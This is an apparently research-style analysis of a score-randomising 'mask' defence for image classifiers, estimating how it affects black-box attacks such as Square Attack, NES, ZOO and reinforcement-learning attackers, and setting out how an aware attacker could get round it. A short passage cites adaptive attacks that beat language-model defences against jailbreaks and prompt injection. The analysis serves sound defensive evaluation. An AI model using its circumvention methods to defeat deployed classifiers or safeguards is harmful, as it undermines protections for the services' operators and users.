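Square Attack compares each new loss with the lowest loss so far, which under the mask is usually low by chance. If an attacker always compared two fresh replies instead, an error rate of 39% would mostly just slow the attack, because good steps would still be accepted more often than bad ones.

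Suppose the top score has been stuck at 0.60 for about 100 queries on a ten-class classifier. In about one draw in a hundred, the largest share exceeds 0.573, which gives a masked margin of 0.371. A typical reply at this top score is 0.474. Once the attack has stored 0.371 as its record, a new candidate has to beat that number. Using the formula for the largest share, the chances of acceptance are:

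| Effect of the candidate on the top score | Chance that the attack accepts it |
|---|---|
| Rises from 0.60 to 0.61 | 0.5% |
| Stays at 0.60 | 1% |
| Falls from 0.60 to 0.59 | 2% |
| Falls from 0.60 to 0.50 | 72% |

The attack still accepts good steps about four times as often as bad ones for changes of 0.01. But it rejects 98% of the small improvements, and each further lucky draw makes the best score so far harder to beat. It accepts most large improvements.

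The mask would therefore hardly affect an attack that finds an adversarial example in a few big steps, but it could stall one that depends on many small gains. Square Attack makes both large and small changes, since its squares start large and shrink. The mask should disturb it most on images that need hundreds of small changes.

Many images take only a few queries to attack. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed a median of 11 queries for ResNet-50 and one for VGG-16. On VGG-16, the initial stripes were enough for at least half of the images on which the attack succeeded. No change to the scores can prevent this, because the attacker hasn't used any feedback yet.

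The attacker is also very unlikely to miss a success. Suppose "dog" overtakes "cat" with a score of 0.46. The mask now returns the dog score exactly and gives cat a random share, 0.06 on average. The attacker's margin drops from about 0.29 just before the switch to about −0.40 just after it, and this drop is much larger than the noise.

The mask probably slows untargeted Square Attack on a ten-class classifier and lowers its success rate within a fixed query budget. The size of both effects depends on the sizes of the steps, which only an experiment could determine.

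### What the errors do to gradient estimates

Gradient estimation is more fragile because it compares the classifier's scores for nearly identical pictures. The true difference between those scores is tiny, but the mask's noise is no smaller.

Suppose NES attacks a ten-class classifier using the margin loss, the top score is 0.60, and the top scores of two opposite noisy copies typically differ by 0.002. The average difference in the masked margin is 0.0026, but the noise in that difference is 0.048, about 18 times as large. To estimate the gradient as well as it could without the mask, the attack needs 1 + 18², or more than 300, times as many pairs. With cross-entropy, the same attack would need no extra queries.

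ZOO is worse off still. Its untargeted objective is the logarithm of the true class's score minus the logarithm of the highest other score. Under the mask, that comes to

log p − log(1 − p) − log M

The noise is now in log M, which doesn't depend on the top score. Its standard deviation is about 0.27 with ten classes and still about 0.17 with 1,000. ZOO then divides the difference between two such objectives by 0.0002, which turns the noise into false slopes of around 1,900. If changing a colour value by 0.05 would shift the objective by 0.1, the true slope is 2, and the attacker would get its sign right about 50.04% of the time.

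Attacks can succeed with poor gradient estimates. Ilyas and colleagues tested this for Bandits by setting 20% of the signs in a gradient correctly and the rest at random, so that about 60% were right. A single step along this rough gradient fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet pictures. ZOO's estimates on a masked classifier would be much less accurate than this, and too poor for the attack to tolerate. ZOO's recommended update rule also scales each step by the size of recent slopes, so it would take normal-sized steps in almost random directions.

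Experiments on a different defence provide evidence that score noise hurts these attacks. In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) added independent normal noise to every score, including the top one, and attacked 100 ImageNet pictures.

| Standard deviation of the added noise | NES success rate | Bandits success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 7% |
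| 0.24 | 1% | 6% |

In Park and colleagues' experiments, ZOO's success rate fell from 69% to zero at the highest noise level. This supports the prediction for ZOO, whose objective includes a score that the mask randomises. The result can't be applied to NES and Bandits in the same way, because the noise in those experiments also disturbed the true class's score, which the mask doesn't disturb.

### Why standard targeted attacks lose their guide

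The mask is most effective against targeted attacks. All the targeted attacks in the table use the target class's score, which the mask hides until the target becomes the top class.

For the cat photo, a step that raises the "truck" score from 0.0025 to 0.0030 at the expense of "dog" does not change the distribution of replies, so the attacker can do no better than chance at judging whether the step helped.

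The masked truck score still carries a very faint signal because it depends on the top score. If the cat score falls from 0.90 to 0.89, there is more probability to share among the other classes, and the average for "truck" rises from 0.0111 to 0.0122. But the masked score varies between replies with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the attacker would still misjudge the step about 48% of the time. The average also rises with any move away from "cat", whether or not it leads towards "truck", so the attacker is at best running a very inefficient untargeted attack.

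Random search would almost stop making progress, again because it compares each reply with the best so far. If the top score stays the same, the truck scores are independent draws from one distribution, so the nth reply has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far. Adding up these chances gives about 5 accepted steps in the first 100 replies, about 10 in the first 10,000 and fewer than 12 in 60,000.

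A real attack needs far more steps than that. Guo and colleagues' successful targeted attacks on ImageNet changed the image by an average of 9.53 in total (ℓ2 distance). SimBA used steps of 0.2 in perpendicular directions, so the total change grows with the square root of the number of steps, and a change of 9.53 takes about 2,270 steps.

The attacker's log might still look encouraging. After 100 replies, the highest truck score would typically be around 0.04, about 17 times the true value, even if the photo were no closer to being labelled a truck.

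Gradient estimation also fails, but more visibly. NES would weight its noise patterns by random numbers and then move every colour value by the usual amount, so the photo would fill with nearly random noise. ZOO's targeted objective contains the logarithm of the truck score, which varies much more than the logarithm of the largest share. With ten classes, the standard deviation of the truck score's logarithm is about 1.24, between four and five times the noise in the untargeted version.

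The mask does not disturb one published targeted attack, the partial-information version of NES, which needs only the top score. The mask returns that score exactly. The attacker starts from a picture of a truck that the classifier labels correctly, and gradually blends in the cat photo while keeping "truck" as the top class. Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet with only the top label and its score available. It succeeded on 93.6% of pictures with a median of 49,624 queries, compared with 99.2% and 11,550 for ordinary NES with all the scores. An attacker who uses this method to get around the mask therefore needs about four times as many queries.

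## What happened when a learning attacker was trained against the mask?

Square Attack and the other methods described so far follow fixed rules, which makes their behaviour against the mask more predictable than that of an attacker that learns from experience. Bakos and colleagues built such an attacker using reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. They trained it against the mask and against three other kinds of reply.

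The agent ended up about as successful against the mask as in the other settings. That result is probably right, but we can learn little from it about score-based attacks. On a few classes the agent did better against the mask than in any other setting, but this finding rests on one training run per setting and could easily be luck.

### What the agent had to do

The experiment used three image classifiers, which Bakos and colleagues adapted to a collection of more than 50,000 photos of German traffic signs. They shrank every photo to 32 by 32 pixels. An attack on one photo, called an episode, went as follows:

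1. The program picks one of the 43 classes at random, and then a photo of that class that the classifier labels correctly.
2. The agent chooses one of the 1,024 pixels and gives it one of eight intensities, so it has 8,192 actions to choose from.
3. The classifier labels the altered photo. If the label is wrong, the attack has succeeded and the episode ends.
4. If the label is still right, the agent changes another pixel, up to a limit of 32 (about 3% of the photo).

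In the paper's opening example, the classifier labels a sign correctly with 100% confidence, but after a single pixel is changed, it mislabels the sign with 57.6% confidence.

The agent lost one point for every change, gained 10 points for fooling the classifier, and lost 10 if it ran out of changes. A success after five changes therefore scored 5 points, while a failure scored −42.

The agent always received the original photo, the altered photo, the difference between them, the true class and the number of changes so far. It also received the classifier's response in one of four forms: the label alone, all 43 true scores, the label and the top score, or the masked scores. Combining three classifiers with four forms of response required 12 training runs, each lasting about 24 hours.

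Bakos and colleagues left the scores out of the reward so that it would be the same for all four replies. Square Attack, a score-based attack, keeps a change if the scores improve, but their agent earned the same −1 for a change that lowered the top score from 0.90 to 0.60 as for a useless one. It had to learn for itself that a low top score often comes shortly before a success. The paper's list of what the agent saw doesn't include earlier scores either, so the agent had no direct way to tell whether its last change had helped.

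### How the agent learned

The agent's policy is a neural network that takes in everything the agent sees and gives each of the 8,192 actions a probability. The agent then draws its next action at random using those probabilities. Bakos and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy.
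2. For each action it took, PPO estimates the advantage, A, which is how much better things went afterwards than the agent could have expected in that situation.
3. PPO adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

A few lucky episodes could easily push the policy too far in one direction, so PPO limits how much it gains from any one change. If r is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises the average of

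min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose the agent had a 10% chance of changing a certain pixel, and the change worked well. Raising that chance to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing until the agent has played a new batch. If the change worked badly, the gain stops at 8%. A small bonus for keeping the choices varied also discourages the policy from settling on a few favourite pixels too soon.

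### Success rates against the four replies

The main measure was the lifetime success rate, the share of all training episodes in which the agent fooled the classifier. The second was the average number of pixels the agent changed in successful episodes. The table gives approximate results for each classifier across the four kinds of reply.

| Classifier | Parameters | Test accuracy | Lifetime success rate | Pixels changed |
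|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 97.0% | 74% | 9.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 7 million | 94.5% | 83% | 6.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 97.0% | 73% | 8.6 |

Early in training, the agents that saw all the true scores or only the top score did better than the other two on all three classifiers. By the end, the lifetime success rates for the four replies were within 1 to 2 points of each other. Bakos and colleagues conclude that noise-based defences can delay a persistent attacker who learns, but don't give lasting protection.

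The attacker started slowly against the mask, even though the masked reply carries the same information as the top score alone. The 42 random numbers seem to have made learning harder at first. The evidence is weak because each setting was run only once, but the pattern appeared on all three classifiers.

The later catching-up is weaker evidence about the mask, because the label-only agents caught up too. During an episode, label-only replies give an agent no new information, since the label stays the same until the attack succeeds. These agents could therefore learn only which pixels to change on which kinds of sign, and that was enough to match the agents that saw every score. If an attacker can do without the scores, hiding or altering them can't make much difference. The experiment shows that the mask doesn't stop this kind of attacker, but it can't show how much the mask slows an attack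 that depends on scores.

The lifetime success rate also depends on both how fast an agent learns and how skilled it becomes. For example, over 100,000 episodes, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time for the first 20,000 and 80% after that has a lifetime rate of 72%. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time for the first 50,000 and 90% after that has a lifetime rate of only 65%, but it is more dangerous by the end.

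A gap of 20 points that lasts for only the first tenth of training adds 2 points to the final difference. The remaining gaps of 1 to 2 points may therefore be left over from early training, with no difference in final skill. To measure final skill, a researcher would have to stop training and test each agent on new photos.

### The classes where the mask seemed to help the attacker

Bakos and colleagues also compared the four replies class by class. They counted a reply as the attacker's best case for a class if the attacker's lifetime success rate was at least 1 point higher with that reply than with any of the other three.

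| Attacker's best case | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 14 classes | 1 class | 11 classes |
| Label only | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Mask | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Top score only, or no clear best | 22 | 31 | 26 |

In seven of the 129 combinations of class and classifier, the attacking agent did best when it faced the mask. Some of its leads were small, at about 1.5 points for the only DenseNet121 class among the seven and for one of the two ResNet18 classes. For the other ResNet18 class, number 37, the lead was about 5 points. The most striking case was class 39 on MobileNetV2, where the agent facing the mask did 16 to 17 points better than the agents that saw all the scores or only the top score, and up to 30 points better than the agent that saw only the label.

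Bakos and colleagues suggest that the noise created an "adversarial training loop". Adversarial training normally means training a classifier on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. In their explanation, the defence instead trains the attacking agent, which becomes stronger by exploiting the randomness as an extra source of information. They also note that the four MobileNetV2 classes (35, 38, 39 and 41) contain visually noisy photos, and suggest that a small, efficient network like MobileNetV2 may be especially vulnerable.

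The paper describes the effect as strongest in the smallest network, weaker in the middle one and limited in the largest, but the figures don't fit this pattern very well. ResNet18, the largest, had two affected classes and a lead of 5 points, while DenseNet121 had one affected class and a lead of 1.5 points. Three networks with different designs are too few to isolate the effect of size anyway, and the paper leaves open whether size is the cause.

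The counts don't suggest that the mask generally helps the attacker, either. At least 52 of the 129 combinations had a clear best case, and the mask won seven of them. If the four replies were interchangeable and luck alone decided the winner, the mask would have won about a quarter of the 52, or 13.

The argument therefore depends mostly on class 39, which stands out partly because its gap is the largest of 129. With enough comparisons, some will look impressive by chance. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns of the same problem in reinforcement learning, where researchers can easily fall into it without noticing when they choose which random seeds to report.

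Still, a 16-point lead is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation between runs. In 20 of ResNet18's 43 classes, no reply led by even 1 point, so runs can't usually have differed by much. If luck explains class 39, it must be a rarer kind. For example, one agent may have happened to find a pattern of pixels that works on this sign and used it for the rest of its training, while the other three never found it.

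A single agent attacks all 43 classes in each run, so such a discovery could also help it on similar signs. Classes 35, 38 and 39 ("ahead only", "keep right" and "keep left") are all white arrows on a blue disc. The four MobileNetV2 classes may therefore reflect one lucky run, and we shouldn't treat them as four separate confirmations.

### Can random scores make an agent better?

The random scores can't be the extra source of information that Bakos and colleagues suggest, because the agent can learn nothing from them beyond the top score. If the agent trained against the mask really did 16 points better, either the random numbers changed how it learned or it got lucky.

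The DenseNet121 results point to the same explanation. The label-only agent did best in 10 classes, although it had less information than any of the others. An ideal learner can ignore extra information, so having more can't hurt it. Something other than information must have moved the results by more than 1 point in these classes, and it could have done the same in the classes where the mask came out ahead.

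Random inputs could conceivably help an agent learn. They might make it act differently each time it sees the same photo, so that it tries more pixels and is less likely to settle on a mediocre pattern. They might also lead it to rely less on the scores and learn more about the signs themselves.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2018) mentions that agents trained with adversarial noise cope better with noise in their environment. This might explain how an agent learns to cope with the mask, but not why it would do better than an agent that never faced noise.

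Extra randomness can also do harm. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) used PPO to train agents that choose Taiwanese shares. When a policy that was already good acted with PPO's usual random exploration, its score fell before any further training. PPO already draws its actions at random, so it isn't obvious that an agent needs more randomness from its inputs.

The mask's noise is also small on this task. The 42 random scores average about 0.0002 when the top score is 0.99 and just under 0.01 when it is 0.60. In the second case, the largest is typically around 0.04. The agent's slow start against the mask suggests that even this much noise may affect learning, but there it slowed the agent down.

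Bakos and colleagues don't test their explanation directly. A researcher could do so by stopping the class 39 agent's training and replacing the random scores with equal shares of the remaining probability. If the agent fools the classifier just as often, it isn't exploiting the random scores during its attacks. The random scores might still have helped it during training, but the only way to check that would be to repeat the training several times with and without them.

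Even if random inputs do make agents better, leaving them out of the reply would only stop attackers who didn't think to add their own.

### How much one training run differs from the next

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines the initial state of the agent's network, the order of the photos and the actions that the agent tries. Bakos and colleagues used the seed 42 throughout to make their work reproducible. They ran four copies of the task in parallel, with seeds 42 to 45, but all four fed the same agent, so these were not four independent runs. The paper gives no error bars.

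One run is a particularly weak basis for conclusions in reinforcement learning. An agent produces its own training data, so a lucky early discovery affects which situations it meets later and what it can learn from them. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a training run to a single rat in a maze. A laboratory that can afford only one rat should study something else, because one rat is not enough to describe the abilities of a species.

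In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm, a close relative of PPO, ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard statistical test found a significant difference between the two averages (p = 0.0016).

An effect can even change direction from one seed to the next. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same training objective gave estimates of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the effect, each statistically significant against that run's own controls. Another run could likewise contradict the result for the class 39 agent. Running more episodes would measure that agent's success rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show what another agent would achieve.

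Fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem, because at best it makes one run repeatable. In *GzDRL* (2026), five PPO runs with the same seed on a simulated hovering task had matching learning curves, while five with different seeds spread widely. But runs with the same seed can also differ. Lin and colleagues ran PPO five times with one seed, and the investment returns covered 70% of the range they found across 100 different seeds. The seed hadn't fixed the order in which the graphics processor did its arithmetic, and tiny rounding differences can grow over a long training run. Bakos and colleagues also trained on a graphics processor, so the same code and seed might not reproduce their result for class 39.

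A few extra runs can still miss rare outcomes. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, about 5% of runs went very badly, and a researcher who did ten runs had a 60% chance of seeing none of them. Doing many runs doesn't remove all uncertainty either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran one algorithm 100 times on a set of Atari games. They found that the median scores from two such experiments with identical settings could still differ by 20%.

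How many runs would the traffic-sign experiment need? Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of seeds determines the risk of a wrong conclusion. A common rule of thumb is that each side of a comparison needs about

16 × (s / d)²

runs, where d is the true difference and s is the standard deviation between runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Nobody has measured s for this experiment. If it were 5 points for a given class, the requirements would be:

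| True difference | Runs needed for each reply |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 400 |
| 2 points | 100 |
| 5 points | 16 |
| 16 points | a handful |

On this assumption, the threshold of 1 point in the class-by-class comparison is far too low for single runs. The class 39 result could be checked with ten runs on MobileNetV2, five with the mask and five with only the top score. At 24 hours each, they would take only ten days on one machine. If the mask really gives the attacker a 16-point lead, the lead should show up clearly in these runs. No one appears to have published such a replication.

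The experiment also lacks a simple baseline. Patterson and colleagues recommend checking whether a much simpler agent, or even one that acts at random, can do the task. Changing up to 32 random pixels might already fool these classifiers quite often. Without the success rate for random changes, we can't tell how much of the 73% to 83% success came from learning, or how much difference the replies could have made.

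### Newer attacks that use reinforcement learning

A later paper, *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of what a better test would look like. They also trained attackers with PPO, using the same software library as Bakos and colleagues. They repeated each training run with three seeds and showed 95% confidence intervals for the learning curves. They also held back half of their pictures during training and tested the trained agents on those.

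Each step of their attack changes five colour values slightly, within a limit of 0.3 on the total change (ℓ2). In the version that performed most consistently, the attack keeps a step only if it lowers the true class's score, and the agent's reward is the fall in the logarithm of that score. On 5,000 unseen CIFAR-10 pictures, the trained agents did better than Square Attack against two of the three classifiers:

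| Classifier | Trained agent, success rate | Square Attack, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59% | 53% |
| VGG-16 | 64% | 61% |
| ViT-B/16 | 28% | 31% |

The gains from learning were moderate. Against ResNet-50, training raised the success rate by an average of 9.3 points across CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photos. The trained agents succeeded on 55% and 43% of their training pictures, so they must have started at roughly 40% on average. Much of their success came from the keep-or-discard rule, which works even when the agent's choices are random. This is why a random baseline matters, although the traffic-sign agent had no such rule and its starting point could be quite different.

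Bakos and colleagues suggest that future work add the scores to their agent's reward, and Domico and colleagues' reward already does something similar. The mask shouldn't disturb that reward, which depends only on the true class's score. The agent's observations would also include about 42 random numbers, which it would have to learn to ignore.

Other attacks use rewards that the mask does alter. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that adds noise to some small patches of a picture and removes it from others. The agent first measures how strongly each patch affects the true class's score, which the mask doesn't change. But its reward also depends on how much probability has moved to the next-highest classes, whose scores the mask randomises.

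The most recent example, RIBA (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*), trains a new agent for every picture. Each agent has an actor, which proposes a change to the whole picture, and a critic, a small neural network that predicts the reward for any proposal. After each query, the critic trains on all the results so far, and the actor then trains against the critic without using any more queries. With changes to each colour value limited to 8 steps out of 255, RIBA fooled a ResNet-18 on every CIFAR-10 picture that the classifier had labelled correctly. It needed a median of 50 queries, compared with 67 for Square Attack and 116 for SimBA.

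RIBA's reward is ZOO's untargeted objective with the sign reversed, so the mask would add the same noise to it, with a standard deviation of about 0.27 for ten classes. A proposal that lowers the top score from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the reward by 0.81 on average, so the agent could still distinguish good proposals from bad ones that differ this much. The critic also learns from many noisy results at once, which should cancel out some of the noise. The mask would probably slow RIBA down on a ten-class problem without stopping it, but neither Krone and colleagues nor Domico and colleagues tested their attacks against the mask.

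| Attack | Scores in the reward | Expected effect of the mask on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bakos and colleagues | None | None |
| Domico and colleagues | True class | None until the attack succeeds |
| Sarkar and colleagues, untargeted | True class and several of the highest others | Partly random |
| Krone and colleagues | True class and highest other class | Partly random |

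## How could an attacker who knows about the mask get round it?

An attacker can discover the Dirichlet mask by submitting the same image twice. For the cat photo, the classifier returns "cat, 0.90" both times, but the scores of the other nine classes change. The attacker can then choose a method that suits the mask. None of the attackers described so far did this. Even the reinforcement-learning agent, which trained against the mask, had to take the random scores as part of its input.

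### Assume the attacker knows

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did much to set the standard for testing defences of image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from one year of a leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Such a defence stops the attacker from calculating which changes to a picture would fool the classifier. Those changes still exist, though, and an attacker who finds them another way can still use them.

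*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three ways this happens. A defence may include a step that has no usable gradient, it may randomise the network or the input, or it may chain so many evaluations that the gradient explodes or vanishes. The mask is closest to the second, but it randomises the output rather than the network or the input.

After that, people who proposed defences began to test them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks adjusted to the defence. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got round thirteen published defences whose proposers had all attempted such tests. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn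 that researchers had come to treat a checklist of five common symptoms of obfuscated gradients as a sufficient test, although some defences obscure gradients without showing these symptoms. They single out defences that inject noise, which often owe their apparent strength to obscured gradients.

The fullest recent statement of the standard is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which attacked 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop users from extracting harmful answers, and others to stop hidden instructions in a document from taking over the model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

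Nasr and colleagues argue that defences should be tested against an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, a principle they trace to the cryptographer Kerckhoffs in 1883. The defender can still limit queries, because every query passes through the defender's own service, so it is reasonable to judge the mask by how many extra queries an attacker who knows about it needs. Fu and colleagues consider adaptive attacks of this kind largely unexplored when the attacker sees only the outputs.

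By this standard, the mask is partly suspect, because its random numbers hinder only attackers who use them. It does hide the true scores of the other classes. An untargeted attacker can largely do without those scores, but a targeted attacker needs another method.

### Minimising the top score

An attacker's simplest response is to discard the random scores and minimise the top score. In Square Attack, this means replacing the margin loss with the true class's score, which changes about one line of code.

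The attacker can then compare any two candidates exactly again. Noise no longer causes the false rejections and lucky best scores that would stall the standard attack, and the attacker needs no extra queries to cancel it out when estimating gradients.

The top score also contains more information about the margin than it may seem to. With p as the top score and z as the logits, the softmax formula gives

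ln[p / (1 − p)] = z(cat) − ln[sum of exp(z) over the other classes]

The last term is a smoothed version of the highest other logit. It is at least as high as that logit and exceeds it by at most ln(K − 1), which is 2.20 with ten classes. For the cat photo, the attacker can estimate the gap between the cat and dog logits as ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.197. The true gap is 2.420, so the estimate is off by only 0.22.

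This formula also shows why an attacker usually doesn't need to know the runner-up. When the picture changes slightly, the right-hand side changes by the change in the cat logit minus a weighted average of the changes in the other logits. Each class's weight is its share of the probability not assigned to "cat", so "dog" has a weight of 80% and each minor class 2.5%. An attacker who pushes the top score down is therefore pushing mostly towards "dog".

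The method works less well when several classes share the remainder. Suppose the attacker has to choose between two altered photos:

| Candidate | cat | dog | Each of the other eight | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.35 |

The attacker keeps candidate B because its top score is lower, even though candidate A is almost classified as a "dog". With all the true scores, the attacker would have kept A. Mistakes like this can waste queries and, in a bad case, could leave the attack stuck with a low top score but no other class close to overtaking "cat".

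The attacker could recover some of the missing information. The limit on the size of the change applies only to the final picture, so the attacker can submit a cat photo distorted beyond that limit and note which wrong label appears first. If that label is "dog", the mask now returns the exact score for "dog". The attacker can then reduce the distortion while keeping that score high.

The attack is probably only slightly weaker without the runner-up's score, since SimBA does well with the true class's score alone. Bakos and colleagues didn't test an attacker of this kind.

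### Why averaging wastes queries here

Attackers usually attack a randomised defence by averaging, a method also called expectation over transformation (EOT). They repeat each query, or send several random variations of it, and average the replies to cancel out the noise. Because of this, Javeri and colleagues argue that random changes to the output can't stop a determined attacker if the defence has to keep the scores meaningful.

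The mask is unusual because the scores it randomises aren't meaningful, so averaging them reveals nothing about the hidden scores.

Averaging repeated replies reduces the noise in the margin loss. With ten classes and a step that lowers the top score from 0.60 to 0.59, a single pair of replies misleads the attacker about whether the step helped about 39% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, the attacker needs about 37 replies for each of the two pictures. Without the mask, one reply per picture would be enough to show that the top score fell.

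Averaging is the standard adaptive test for a random defence. A researcher who ran only that test might report that the mask makes small steps take 37 times as many queries, even though an attacker who briefly examined the replies would need no extra queries.

### Starting from a picture of the target class

A targeted attacker can get round the mask with the partial-information version of NES, which Ilyas and colleagues designed for services that return only the highest scores. To make the cat photo come out as "truck", it works as follows:

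1. The attacker takes a picture that the classifier labels "truck" and limits how far each colour value may differ from the cat photo. The limit is generous at first, so the picture is still a truck.
2. Using NES, the attacker queries noisy copies of the picture and estimates which changes would raise the truck score.
3. The attacker takes a step in that direction. If the label changes, a smaller step replaces it.
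4. The attacker tightens the limit a little, which forces the picture closer to the cat photo. If "truck" can't stay on top, the attacker relaxes the limit again and tightens it more gradually.
5. These steps repeat until every colour value is within 0.05 of the cat photo and the label is still "truck".

Raising the truck score in steps 2 and 3 lets the attacker tighten the limit in step 4. If a noisy copy gets another label, its masked truck score is random, and the attacker has to discard that score or count it as zero.

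Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier that gave three kinds of reply. They used 1,000 pictures for each of the first two rows below and 100 for the third. The last column shows the cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price they quote for one commercial service in 2018.

| Reply | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
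| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The second row also holds for a masked version of the same classifier. The extra queries are real protection, and the best the mask offers against an attacker who knows about it, but the service would get the same protection by leaving out the other scores.

The attack also works on deployed systems. Ilyas and colleagues used it for a targeted attack on Google's image-labelling service, which returned at most ten classes and gave scores that didn't add up to one.

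### Using the labels alone

The mask has no effect on attacks that use only the predicted label. In 2018, making a classifier give a particular label this way took 2.7 million queries per picture, which was hardly practical. Ilyas and colleagues had to substitute for the missing score by adding random noise to a picture many times and counting how often the label stayed the same.

HopSkipJump, a standard label-only attack from 2020, uses the noise more efficiently. It starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original until it is just beside the boundary between the two labels. It then sends the classifier noisy copies of this picture, notes which side of the boundary each one falls on, and combines the noise patterns to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It takes a step in that direction, then moves back to the boundary at a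 point closer to the original. SurFree skips the estimate and chooses its directions from the geometry of the boundary.

Newer attacks such as RayS, ADBA and the one by Liu and colleagues replace fine-grained directions with lists of plus and minus signs, which move every colour value up or down by the same amount. The attacker flips the signs in one block of the picture and checks whether a smaller change is now enough to alter the label. If it is, the attacker keeps the flip. The search then moves on to other blocks, and later to smaller ones.

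Liu and colleagues compared these methods in untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet images and changing each colour value by at most 0.05. The table gives the success rates at three query budgets.

| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100% |

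With the largest of these budgets, their attack needed 180 queries on average and a median of 39. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues under the same limit, Square Attack averaged 74 queries on an undefended ResNet-50 with every score available. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different pictures, but it suggests that even a perfect score-altering defence would now only double or triple the number of queries this kind of untargeted attack needs. On four commercial labelling services, including Google's, Liu and colleagues needed only about 10 to 20 queries.

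Label-only attacks still need more queries when the limit is on the total change to the picture, or when the attacker wants a particular label. Xu and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured the average total change (ℓ2) left in the picture after a given number of queries. They count an attack as successful if the total change is below about 16.4.

| Method | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
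|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 33.0 | 19.5 |
| SurFree | 38.5 | 13.8 | 74.9 | 39.0 | 23.2 |
| ARS-OPT-S (theirs) | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| PARS-OPT (theirs, with two substitute models) | 9.9 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 17.2 | 12.3 |

In targeted attacks, the older methods were still above the threshold on average after 20,000 queries, while ARS-OPT-S got below it within 10,000.

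Two attacks from 2026 are designed to work with fewer queries. The attack in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) helps a targeted attacker with the first step, finding any direction that leads to the target class. On ImageNet, a sign pattern taken from a picture of the target class led there 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for one taken from an unrelated picture. The attack generates many varied target-class patterns and tests each with a single query. On three sets of pictures, it had a higher success rate than five rival methods at every query limit tested, from 500 to 5,000. The attack in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches through a compressed description of the picture instead of its pixels. After 5,000 queries, the altered pictures are nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

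A targeted attacker facing the mask today would probably ignore the top score as well and use one of these methods. The partial-information attack needed nearly 50,000 queries, though on a different classifier and with a different limit on how much the input could change. The direct comparison by Suya and colleagues, described earlier, also supports this choice.

### Borrowing another model

The mask can't interfere with a transfer attack either, because the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model. Anyone could train a substitute similar to the traffic-sign classifiers that Bakos and colleagues defended, because those are standard networks trained on a public collection of photos.

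Transfer attacks need few queries to the target model, but they are unreliable. Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial examples don't always transfer to the target model, particularly in targeted attacks, and Khine and colleagues give the same reason for preferring to query the target. Liu and colleagues add that methods guided by a substitute model perform much worse when the substitute has a different architecture from the target or was trained on a different kind of image.

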